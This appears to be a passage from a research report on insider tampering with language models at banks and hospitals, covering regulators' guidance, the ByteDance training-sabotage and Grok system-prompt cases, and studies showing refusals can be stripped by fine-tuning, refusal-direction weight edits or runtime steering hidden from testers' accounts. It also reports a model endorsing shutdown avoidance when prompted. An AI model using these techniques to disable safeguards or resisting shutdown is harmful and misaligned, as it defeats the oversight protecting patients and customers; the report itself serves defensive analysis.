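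The model that drafts loan memos is therefore outside the guidance. The guidance might apply, however, if the bank fine-tunes the same open-weight model to read a loan file and return a risk grade from one to ten. That use seems to fit the guidance's definition of a model, which is a complex method that turns data into quantitative estimates using statistical, economic or financial theories. But the underlying model is generative, and the guidance does not specify which description takes priority. A cautious bank would validate the fine-tuned model like any other credit model.

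The definition of a model is also narrower than in 2011, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank might still need it if it has unusually many models or unusually complex ones.

The guidance is not enforceable, even for large banks and conventional models, and regulators will not criticize a bank just for departing from it. According to a footnote, they can still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. For tools that the guidance does not cover, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls, according to another footnote. A bank with a local language model therefore needs suitable controls, but regulators have not specified which ones.

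According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk, particularly banks' use of AI. Regulators often use such requests to collect comments before writing new rules or guidance.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, 2026, the OCC gave its bank examiners a separate framework for AI, described in its *Super Intelligence* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-54. The OCC considers the framework the first of its kind, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026). Neither that article nor Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) mentions the request for information, so the agencies may not have published it yet.

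Following an executive order from the autumn of 2026, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" for everything that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, along with the technology's promise and potential. The framework's title is therefore misleading for readers who know "superintelligence" from debates about AI that far exceeds human ability. The legal definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, which includes a small open-weight model on a single server. The framework says it applies more to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance already covers the rest.

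It has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six "pillars". Purpose covers what a system may do, risk covers what happens if it fails, and control covers preventing unauthorized or unsafe actions. Oversight covers who monitors the system and who is accountable for it, resilience covers recovery from failures, and assurance calls for evidence that the controls still work.

The OCC sorts uses of AI into risk tiers based on the possible consequences, how much authority the bank gives the system, and how closely people oversee it. It gives less weight to how advanced the technology is, so a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that helps staff with drafts. This approach suits agents well, but it may understate the danger from a model that only writes text. A model that drafts loan memos takes no action itself, yet a false memo can lead a loan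 officer to approve a bad loan. The officer's review lowers that risk only if the officer checks the memo against the file.

The cybersecurity component of the OCC's framework mentions identity and access management, the integrity of data and models, secure development and incident response, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Model integrity is the most relevant of these to the risk that someone alters a model, because a bank that takes it seriously has to check whether the weights on its server are still the ones it approved. The framework also suggests that a bank treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of the attack surface, the places where an attacker could get in.

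Change control comes up in several components but has none of its own. A bank may reassess a use after a "material change", consider its legal duties during change management, and report significant changes internally. Much depends on who decides whether a change is material, as with "critical" changes to the devices that European hospitals make themselves.

The assurance pillar includes testing, internal audit, and a component that covers both documentation and auditability. Grouping them makes sense because an auditor checking whether a control worked in March needs records from March.

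The OCC says that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, which is why Morrison Foerster's summary uses the word "may" throughout. Newsroom America reports that banks are not expected to use the framework to assess themselves. They probably will anyway, since they can learn from it what an examiner might ask. Schroeder notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it isn't binding.

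### Do general duties fill the gap?

Bankers and commentators disagree about how much the exclusion of generative AI matters. The American Bankers Association welcomed the April guidance because it leaves room for innovation. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, agrees that the 2011 rules suited language models poorly, but argues that the agencies should have replaced them. It also predicts that examiners will keep asking how a bank tests its generative AI and who challenges the results, because every bank must operate safely and soundly.

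There is evidence for that prediction. A Reuters report in The Daily Record (2026) quotes an unnamed source as saying that AI comes up in every bank examination, although regulators were not yet prescribing what banks should do. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners have tools they can use without new federal rules. Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, points out that the old approach assumed a bank could fully understand a model's behaviour before using it, and suggests that banks may have to work out suitable controls from first principles.

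Information security standards dating from 2001 also require American banks to consider access controls, separation of duties and dual control (requiring two people for a sensitive step), and to adopt these measures where appropriate. The standards should apply to a model that reads loan files, because it is part of a system that holds customer information. But they are meant to protect customers' data, so a bank could satisfy them and still let a single engineer change what the model writes.

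General duties also depend on examiners to enforce them, and in 2026 the agencies narrowed what examiners do. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that in August the OCC and the FDIC adopted standards that direct examiners' attention to material financial risks and away from process and documentation. In September the head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, limited the number of days examiners can spend at a bank, according to *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* (Sanneh, 2026). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged the agencies to drop the August standards, saying they could hinder oversight of AI risks.

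The August standards matter here because change control is largely process and documentation. A bank that lets one engineer train, approve and install an adapter may suffer no loss for years. An examiner who notices this might now find it harder to criticize the bank before anything goes wrong. General duties therefore probably give a bank a strong reason to avoid a foreseeable disaster, but a weaker reason to have a second person approve every new adapter.

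### State, European and Singaporean approaches

State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). These banks also have a federal regulator, and many are far below the $30 billion threshold. On September 16, 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the state agencies' umbrella group, published questions, document lists and risk tiers that state examiners may use to inspect AI. The material also covers state-licensed nonbank financial companies (CSBS, 2026). State examiners therefore had a guide to AI seven weeks before the OCC's examiners did, and their guide covers small lenders that the April guidance mostly does not.

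Small banks can also use the Treasury Department's glossary of AI terms and its risk management framework for financial firms. *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) describes them as the first two of six planned resources.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is binding and deals more directly with insiders. It has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025, and it covers computer systems in general, with no exception for generative AI. Firms must record, test, assess, approve and verify all changes to their systems, including changes to software and security settings. Under detailed rules from 2024, the people who approve a change must be independent of those who request it and carry it out. Firms must also protect their logs against tampering.

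An engineer at a bank in Frankfurt who trained a new adapter should not be able to approve its release. A weight file clearly affects how a system behaves, but there is some doubt about smaller changes. Staff may think of a system prompt as text rather than software and edit it without approval. If the engineer still has the access rights to skip approval, DORA makes the bank answerable to its supervisor for leaving them in place.

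DORA has extensive rules on banks' contracts with technology providers, such as what a contract must contain and how the bank should plan to end it. A bank that rents a model has to follow these rules, but one that downloads a model and runs it on its own hardware has no such contract for the model. It therefore loses an outside check, as hospitals do when they build medical devices rather than buy them.

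Singapore's approach falls between the American and European ones. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions that explicitly cover generative AI and agents. Institutions would keep an up-to-date inventory of their AI and assess each use by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. They would then apply controls throughout each system's life, including testing, monitoring and change management. The authority's guidelines are not law, but it considers how well an institution follows them when assessing its risk.

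| Rules | Cover a language model that drafts loan memos? | Binding? | Changes to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance of April 2026 (Federal Reserve) | No | No | Affect when a bank validates the model again |
| Examiner framework of November 2026 (OCC) | Yes | No | A bank may reassess the use after a material change |
| DORA | Yes, as part of the bank's computer systems | Yes | Someone independent must approve them |
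| Singapore's proposed guidelines | Yes | No, but the regulator considers compliance | Need change management in proportion to the risk |

For a malicious engineer, the last column matters most, and only DORA firmly requires a second person.

### A French bank's central platform

BNP Paribas, a large French bank, announced in 2025 that it had set up an internal platform that gives its business units access to language models run in its own data centres. The platform offers open-source models alongside those of Mistral AI, a French developer, and the bank planned to add models trained on its internal data.

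A shared platform makes it much easier to keep an inventory of models. If each department ran its own server, the risk team would have to find every server, and a department could install an adapter that nobody else knew about. With one platform, the bank can require every model to pass the same tests before departments can use it.

However, a mistake or sabotage on the shared platform could affect staff throughout the bank instead of one department, so a second approver and close monitoring matter more there. A central platform is probably still safer, because a bank can more easily pay for those controls on one system than on fifty.

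### Firms outside regulated sectors

A law firm, factory or software company has no equivalent of a bank examiner, and usually nobody inspects how it manages its models. General laws on privacy and negligence still apply. Some evidence of what such firms do comes from surveys, but companies that sell security or advice have paid for many of them.

For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 600 organizations worldwide that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 63% had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. Among those with a policy, about a third regularly checked for unapproved AI. The report also found that 13% of the organizations had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and that 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI.

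The 97% figure covers only the 78 organizations, 13% of the 600 in the sample, that had already had an AI-related breach. About 76 of them lacked access controls, which doesn't show that 97% of all firms do. The sample also includes banks and hospitals, and it mixes organizations that rent AI with those that run their own. IBM sells security products, so it has an interest in alarming results. The 63% figure comes from a larger group and is more useful, but organizations that have had a breach may be worse prepared than others, and many firms have probably written policies since early 2025.

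The first American Banker article cites a 2026 report by the consulting firm Deloitte in which only 21% of companies had a mature way of governing AI agents, while close to three-quarters planned to use agents within two years. The article does not give the survey's sample size. Regulated firms may not be far ahead. In *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, Shaw (2026) reports that few American investment firms have clear policies on human oversight of AI.

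Governance also requires more than a policy. The American Banker article describes governance as auditable evidence that people follow an instruction, such as a ban on unapproved tools, and a defined consequence when they don't. By that standard, many of the firms that reported having a policy in a survey would still lack governance.

Insurance and contracts could in principle do some of what regulators do for banks, since an insurer may demand controls before it covers a risk. The same article suggests this is not happening reliably. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. Contracts with AI vendors, the article adds, limit the vendor's liability to twelve months of fees. A firm that runs an open-weight model may be unable to recover even that amount. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache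 2.0 licence, which provides the model without warranty, so if an employee alters a firm's copy and a customer loses money, the firm will probably bear the loss.

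## Employees who altered AI systems at ByteDance and xAI

Two AI developers have said publicly that their own staff altered their systems. In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with model training, and it later sued him. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice blamed the behaviour of its chatbot, Grok, on staff changes to a system prompt. These are the best-documented public cases of insiders misusing write access or using it carelessly, though both companies are very different from an organization such as a hospital with one server.

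### The intern at ByteDance

Tian Keyu joined ByteDance's commercial technology team as an intern in 2021, while an undergraduate at Beihang University in Beijing. He stayed for three years, including after he moved to Peking University for graduate study. By 2024 the team was training image and video generators on a shared cluster, a large group of linked machines, and its projects competed for GPUs. Tian ran one of the biggest projects.

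In an internal notice that November, ByteDance accused Tian of attacking a research project's training runs, according to *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026), a critical article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Tian gave his first full account on a podcast in October 2026. Less than 13 hours later, a long public statement signed by five former colleagues contradicted him. *田柯宇“投毒”疑云*, from the technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), compares all three versions.

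| | Tian's interview | ByteDance's notice | The colleagues' statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | About ten days | June and July 2024 | March to July 2024 |
| Target | One other intern's programs | A research project's training runs | Two projects, LlamaGen (images) and Goku (video) |
| Method | Stopped or froze the programs by hand, about five times | Wrote and altered code | Altered a model's weights and the training software on the shared cluster |
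| Motive | The other intern was taking colleagues' computing power | Unhappy with how the team divided its resources | Suggests that Tian's own project was short of GPUs |

In all three versions, Tian deliberately interfered with someone else's work, and each version implies that his access made it easy. Tian says that the intern he targeted had administrator rights and used them to stop other people's programs, and that complaints to the team leader changed nothing. If that is true, at least two interns could halt their colleagues' training.

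The colleagues say the trouble began with LlamaGen, a small project that used fewer than 100 GPUs. They allege that Tian altered the weights of a ready-made language model that LlamaGen depended on. LlamaGen trained badly, but its author fixed the problem by downloading a fresh copy of the model from Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models, and nobody suspected sabotage.

Goku was a larger target. Its training runs broke down every day or two at first, and later barely lasted two or three hours. At the worst point, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the runs around the clock. The colleagues say Tian made the sabotage look like random software or hardware faults. He attended the meetings where they discussed what to check next, and they allege that he changed his code to stay ahead of them.

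On July 30 a team member happened to notice altered code on one machine. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had used it. Tian told the team leader that he had wanted to study the code, and the team did not pursue the matter because it lacked direct proof. The next day another colleague found suspicious programs in Tian's personal folder. ByteDance's security staff then questioned him.

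Tian had given colleagues an image generator to test every day, supposedly the model his project was training. The statement also alleges that it was really PixArt, an open-source model anyone could download, and that Tian's software secretly added the word "City" to every request so that nobody would notice the resemblance. Testers had wondered why buildings kept appearing in the background.

凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), from the news site Phoenix, checked the public profiles of three of the five people who vouched for the statement and found them consistent with their claims to have worked at ByteDance. The five were in a position to know what happened, but some of them led the projects that were harmed, and most of the documents come from their side. Tian denies touching anyone else's experiments, and neither he nor ByteDance had answered the new allegations when the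 article appeared.

### What it cost, and what the court decided

In October 2024 rumours spread in China that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost over $10 million. The cost figure appeared in the headline of Rogelberg's (2024) article, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern*. ByteDance called the rumours seriously exaggerated. According to TechNode (2024), the company said Tian had disrupted a research project but no official projects or other business.

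A month later ByteDance sued the intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), plus expenses and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) notes that Chinese companies rarely sue interns or ask for so much. ByteDance had reason to understate the damage when reassuring the public and to overstate it in court, so neither account is a neutral estimate.

The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract and confiscated his wages. Bloomberg saw the ruling, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). The judges rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for an apology. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of pay plus ByteDance's legal costs. If that is right, the sum is a poor measure of how much computing time the team lost. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still undecided as of the latest reports, in mid-October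 2026.

By then investors had put nearly $30 million into Tian's new AI company. An organization probably shouldn't rely on the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit to deter an angry employee.

ByteDance announced that it had disciplined Tian by ending the internship and informing Tian's university and two anti-fraud industry groups. It does not seem to have announced any new limits on who can change shared training software. 凤凰网 concludes that a team sharing code and machines cannot rely on trust alone to decide who may change what.

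### Grok's system prompt

In February 2025, users of the social network X found a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone at the company for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). According to eWeek, Babuschkin said that the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the change would help, that code reviewers had missed it, and that Musk had not been involved.

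xAI removed the line as soon as users complained. They could find it because the company let them read the prompt. The restriction was brief, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, but xAI gave no exact duration.

If Babuschkin's account is right, this was a careless insider.

The May incident was more serious. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up the false claim that South Africa is committing "white genocide", whatever people asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics.

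Users noticed at once because the replies were public. On the evening of May 15, xAI said an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that, according to xAI, whoever made the change had circumvented the usual review of prompt changes. xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*.

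xAI did not name the person or explain the motive. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that the company didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. It is therefore impossible to tell from outside whether this was sabotage, a political act or a badly judged experiment. Some observers suspected the company's leadership. Platformer notes that people had asked since soon after Grok's launch whether Musk or his lieutenants meddled with its answers. No public evidence settles the question, and a company in xAI's position has an obvious interest in blaming one unnamed employee.

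xAI published no estimate of the damage in either case. In May the harm was mostly to people who read false and inflammatory claims, and to xAI's reputation. At ByteDance the victims were colleagues who lost months of work, and the public never saw the affected models misbehave. That difference probably explains much of the gap in timing. Thousands of strangers were reading Grok's replies, whereas a few engineers at ByteDance were staring at faults that had a dozen innocent explanations.

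### Would a second person have stopped them?

Second-person review means that someone other than the author must approve a change before it takes effect. In a software team, the author submits the new version, a colleague reads the changed lines, and a program installs the version only after the colleague approves it. Separation of duties extends this to whole jobs. For example, the person who trains a model cannot also release it, and the person who releases it cannot edit the record of the release. Neither control is much use if people can change the live system directly.

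xAI already had review in February 2025, and it failed. The new line was a single English sentence, so the reviewers either didn't read it properly or saw nothing wrong with it. Reviewers from the same team may share the author's assumptions, or may approve small changes out of habit. A hospital could ask a clinician to approve edits to its system prompt, since reading one takes no programming skill. The clinician would be well placed to spot an instruction to leave out dose warnings, say, that an engineer had added to make answers shorter.

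In May the weakness was enforcement. If Grok's servers had accepted only prompts approved by a second person, the prompt's author would have needed an accomplice or the power to change the servers. The checks xAI promised seem aimed at this gap. Under the same rule, a prompt administrator at a hospital using Open WebUI could no longer edit the hospital's prompt directly in the settings page. The hospital would have to keep the approved text somewhere else and have a program copy it in.

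Review would also have helped at ByteDance, but only together with narrower permissions. If the colleagues are right, Tian's permissions on the training machines let him replace software that everyone used, and nobody reviewed the changes because he never submitted them. Removing those permissions would have stopped most of the alleged sabotage of Goku. Researchers sometimes need to modify their tools, which is one reason research teams grant such permissions freely. Staff running a hospital server that only answers doctors' questions need them much less.

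The colleagues also reproduce what they describe as a March 2024 entry from ByteDance's internal code history, showing that Tian submitted the change to the weights that LlamaGen relied on. If the entry is genuine, the evidence was available for about four months before anyone looked. Organizations can use change records to identify a culprit afterwards, but the records only help with prevention if someone reads them.

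The alleged swap of the image generator is the most useful example for hospitals because separating duties did not prevent it. Tian supplied the model and an engineer installed it. According to 虎嗅网, Tian had packaged the software so that the engineer could not see how it worked. The engineer could confirm that it ran, but not which model it contained. A hospital system administrator who installs whatever file the machine-learning engineer sends would be in the same position.

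This difficulty applies to weights in general. A reviewer can read a changed prompt in a minute, but can't tell from the numbers in an adapter what the model will say. The second person has to review the training examples and program, then either run the training or watch it run on a machine that the engineer can't alter. Testing the finished model also helps, though it can miss a narrow change. All this takes hours, so a busy team will be tempted to skip it.

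A small hospital may have only one engineer who understands the model. It could still allow only someone in the IT department to install new weights, and have that person refuse any file without a test report signed by a clinician. Neither of them could fully judge the engineer's work, but the engineer would have to deceive two people instead of none. Urgent repairs need an exception, which usually lets one person act alone at night, alerts a colleague automatically, and requires a review the next morning. With such an alert, a colleague at xAI might have learned of a change made at 3:15 a.m. before the public did.

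None of this constrains an organization that wants the change. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in July 2025 xAI itself told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and that users complained of a tilt to the right. xAI later reversed prompt changes after Grok gave racist responses (The Decoder, 2025). Because xAI published the prompts, outsiders could at least see what the company had approved. A hospital could similarly show its system prompt to all its doctors.

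### No public case from a hospital or bank

As of December 2026, there seems to be no publicly documented case of an employee tampering with a language model at an organization that uses models rather than developing them, such as a hospital or bank.

ByteDance and xAI are imperfect guides to what insiders might do at a hospital or lender. Their staff have unusual skills, and projects at ByteDance were competing for scarce GPUs, which created a motive that a ward nurse or loan officer is unlikely to have. A hospital's insiders are more likely to act out of a grudge or for money. But ByteDance had specialists watching its training runs day and night, and by the colleagues' account they still took months to find the cause. A hospital with one engineer would probably take longer, especially if that engineer was responsible.

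Such a case could easily stay hidden. Because language models make mistakes anyway, a doctor who sees a false drug interaction will normally assume it is one of them, and Saint-Luc's experience suggests that few doctors will report it. Even if the hospital investigates, it may just replace the faulty file, as LlamaGen's author did, which would fix the problem but destroy the evidence that someone had altered the file.

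An organization that identifies an employee who tampered with a model has little reason to announce it. Publicity could frighten patients and invite lawsuits, while a quiet dismissal carries little risk. Data breach laws generally require notice when personal information gets out, but a model can give bad advice without leaking any. Reports to a regulator or an accreditation body may be confidential. ByteDance confirmed its case only in October 2024, two months after the dismissal, when rumours were already spreading. xAI could hardly have kept its case quiet, since anyone on X could read the replies.

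There may also have been no cases yet. Saint-Luc and Magdeburg opened their systems to staff only in 2025, and at most hospitals very few people can overwrite a model's weights. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence either way, and even weaker evidence about careless changes, which the person responsible may never notice.

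## Deliberate removal of refusals, tested on 21 open models

There is no public case from a hospital or bank to study, so the best evidence on whether a determined employee could remove a model's refusals comes from experiments. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the refusals from 21 open-weight models and succeeded with every one.

### How the researchers measured success

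The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had at most 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of one Llama model, each with extra training to resist tampering. The team tampered with each model in nine ways. Two were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless material, which imitates an honest engineer's mistake. Six trained the model on harmful material, and the last disturbed the model's internal activity while it ran, without changing its weights.

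A method may fail in one configuration and work in another, so the team tried 40 configurations for every pairing of model and method. They chose the one that produced the most harmful answers while preserving at least 90% of the model's original score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects. A model that started at 45%, for example, had to score at least 40.5%. Without this limit, the most harmful-looking version of one Qwen model fell from 59% to 18% on the exam, so it would be of little use to a criminal.

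The harmfulness score is called StrongREJECT and runs from 0 to 1. A second language model reads each answer and decides whether it is a refusal (1) or not (0). It also marks how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescale both marks to run from 0 to 1. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the formula:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

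An answer rated 4 for specificity (0.75 after rescaling) and 5 for convincingness (1 after rescaling) scores 0.875, the average of the two. Any refusal scores 0. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which introduced the score, also counts an answer as a refusal if it contains no specific help. Without this rule, a model could score highly with a fluent answer to a different question.

The formula has no term for whether the answer is correct. A detailed, persuasive answer can still be wrong, so an average of 0.9 doesn't mean nine answers in ten would work.

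### No model held out

For each of the 21 models, at least one kind of tampering produced a score above 0.74. Among the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defence, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Tampering did not account for all of this, since Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model already scored 0.64 before it was modified.

One specialized kind of harmful training did the most damage in 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful material averaged 0.82, or 0.81 when the team trained only an adapter. An insider who didn't know the best method could therefore do almost as much damage with plain fine-tuning. The smallest models scored somewhat lower, mainly because their harmful answers were vaguer. They refused about as often as the larger models.

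The exact figures depend on which model scores the answers. When Hossain and colleagues rescored the answers with a different model, the average score for an undefended Llama model under malicious tampering fell from 0.85 to 0.76. The finding that tampering worked on every model is therefore safer to rely on than the 0.74 figure.

Many organizations run larger models than these. In a smaller set of trials, harmful adapter training brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion version. It brought a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for a smaller Llama. Larger size doesn't seem to protect a model, although the team tested nothing as large as the 235-billion-parameter model at Saint-Luc.

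Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared models of up to 405 billion parameters before and after removing their safeguards. They estimated each model's dangerous ability by multiplying its rate of compliance with dangerous requests by its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge. The difference between the intact and altered versions grew with model size, because larger models have more dangerous knowledge. The measure is only a rough estimate of dangerous ability, since passing a multiple-choice test is very different from helping someone build a weapon.

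### Defences built into the weights

Because anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch off its filters, researchers have tried to train models whose refusals survive tampering.

The five defended models in the main test mostly did no better than the original. The best used TAR, which simulates tampering during training and rewards the model for still refusing afterwards. This made refusals somewhat sturdier, lowering the worst score by 0.12. But a hospital that installed this model would get much worse advice, because it scored only 18% on the exam before any attack, compared with about 45% for the original. Some of the gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

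Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences to each of three models, producing another 21 defended models to attack. None resisted all the attacks while staying useful. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' exam scores to between 7% and 9%, about what guessing would achieve with ten choices per question. Those models still became harmful after tampering.

The defences did better against a weaker attack, in which the training was short and only a small part of the material was harmful. With one defence tuned for this situation, a Qwen model scored 0.07 instead of 0.56. The same defence helped less on a Llama model, which scored 0.41 instead of 0.56. A careless engineer might do something similar to the weak attack by training on files that contain a few bad examples, so a built-in defence could be worth having, even though full-strength training on harmful material still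 pushed the tuned models to 0.82 or higher.

Casper and colleagues found that developers of such defences commonly report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but outside testers have overcome the best defences within several hundred training steps. They add that even an attack that needs thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Attackers can also get past refusals without training the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two low-compute methods against TAR and a defence called SEAM, which makes harmful training ruin the model's general abilities. One method edits the weights directly to suppress refusal, and the other supplies the first few words of a compliant answer for the model to continue. The share of harmful requests that succeeded was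 mostly below 10% before the attacks and rose to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the defence and the set of requests.

Those figures somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because the researchers made up to 96 edited versions of a model and counted a request as successful if any version answered it. Someone working alone could switch between versions, but an insider who alters a shared hospital model has to pick one. On one set of requests, an 8-billion-parameter model with SEAM answered 73% when all 96 versions counted and 58% when the researchers chose a single version in advance. With TAR, the figures were 26% and 6%, compared with 5% without any attack. TAR may therefore offer real resistance to this kind of edit, though it reduces accuracy as already described.

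Kuo and colleagues also tested a defence that simulates the weight edit during training. It reduced the edit's success rate on a small Google model from 93% to 49%. They argue that defences of this kind will keep failing as long as the model retains the harmful knowledge.

Developers can try to keep that knowledge out by removing dangerous material from the training data. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call this one of the most durable defences available. According to Casper and colleagues, it seems to work for whole fields of scientific knowledge, such as that relevant to biological weapons, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Even a model that never learned about a danger can use a document about it that someone pastes into the prompt. Removing this material is also a problem for hospitals, because their doctors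 need a model that knows about poisons and fatal doses.

In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Hossain calls for more rigorous assessment and procurement of AI in health care and other public services. A buyer who ran these tests could avoid a model that, like Mistral's, complies with harmful requests even before anyone alters it. But removing refusals worked on every model in the study, so the buyer would still need to control who can alter the model afterwards.

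### Why refusals are easy to remove

A model learns most of what it knows from a very large amount of text. Its developer then trains it to refuse harmful requests in a much shorter stage, which leaves the earlier knowledge in place. Someone who wants harmful answers therefore only needs to disable the refusals and has to teach the model very little.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the average internal activity of 13 chat models on harmful and harmless requests, and found one direction in each model that largely controlled refusal. A direction is a pattern of raising some of the numbers in the model's activity and lowering others in fixed proportions. Erasing this direction made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one of Google's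 Gemma models declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

The researchers erased the direction from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing, without any training. After the same change, the largest model in each of the five families scored within about 1.5 percentage points of its original result on three standard exams. All five lost between 1 and 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The researchers think this may be because some of its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse. They also acknowledge that nobody knows exactly what the direction represents. It could be refusal itself, or something like danger.

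Later research suggests that refusals are more complex, but gives no reason to think they are sturdier. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied eleven sets of requests, some harmful and others incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. They found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, but adding any of them had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. With the direction for harmful requests erased, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete or impossible requests.

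The remaining refusals matter in a hospital, where a doctor needs the model to indicate when a letter doesn't contain the answer. Joad and colleagues also built a direction from all eleven sets, and erasing it suppressed refusals of every kind. A clumsy or excessive edit could therefore leave doctors with a model that produces a guess instead of a request for more information.

*Minionese* (2026) describes other research that separates recognizing harm from refusing. A model can internally represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

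A system prompt can sometimes restore some of the lost refusals. In one test by Arditi and colleagues, an edited Llama 2 model answered 23% of harmful requests with its default system prompt, which includes safety rules, and 80% without it. The edited Qwen models answered about as often either way, so the protection depends on the model. Still, the possible protection is one more reason for a hospital to have different people control the prompt and the weights.

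### Steering leaves the files alone

An insider who controls the serving software can get the same result by steering, which replaces a layer's activity h with h′ = h + αv while the model runs. If v is the refusal direction, a positive α makes the model refuse more and a negative α makes it refuse less. Arditi and colleagues show that erasing the direction while the model runs is mathematically equivalent to their edit of the weights, so the answers are the same. But the weight files on disk don't change, so comparing them with clean copies would not reveal the tampering.

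The system administrator or the machine-learning engineer could also write the steering code to apply to only one account. Doctors and a clinical committee testing the model through its own accounts would then all see normal refusals.

Steering also has legitimate uses, such as making a hospital's model more cautious, but the access that lets an engineer increase caution also lets the engineer reduce it. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, calls these authorized and unauthorized steerability, using "steering" for any way of shifting a model's behaviour. The experiments added short instructions to the end of the prompt. When the instruction encouraged a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to protect its own ability to act, 82% of its answers proposed or endorsed behaviour such as avoiding shutdown. When the instruction forbade this, the share was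 3%. Hoscilowicz argues that open-weight models currently offer little separation between the two kinds of control. Organizations therefore have to separate them through permissions.

### The argument that anyone can do this at home

If refusals are this easy to remove, a hospital might reasonably wonder why it should protect them. An employee who wants help with a scam can download an altered model at home, so making refusals harder to remove at work would seem to prevent almost nothing.

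Arditi and colleagues argue that their simpler method for removing refusals doesn't substantially change the risk of releasing a model, because people could already remove them by fine-tuning. This is an argument about marginal risk, the harm that something adds to what people could already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk compared with existing technologies.

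Applied to an employee at a hospital or bank, the argument has four premises:

1. The employee can get an altered model elsewhere.
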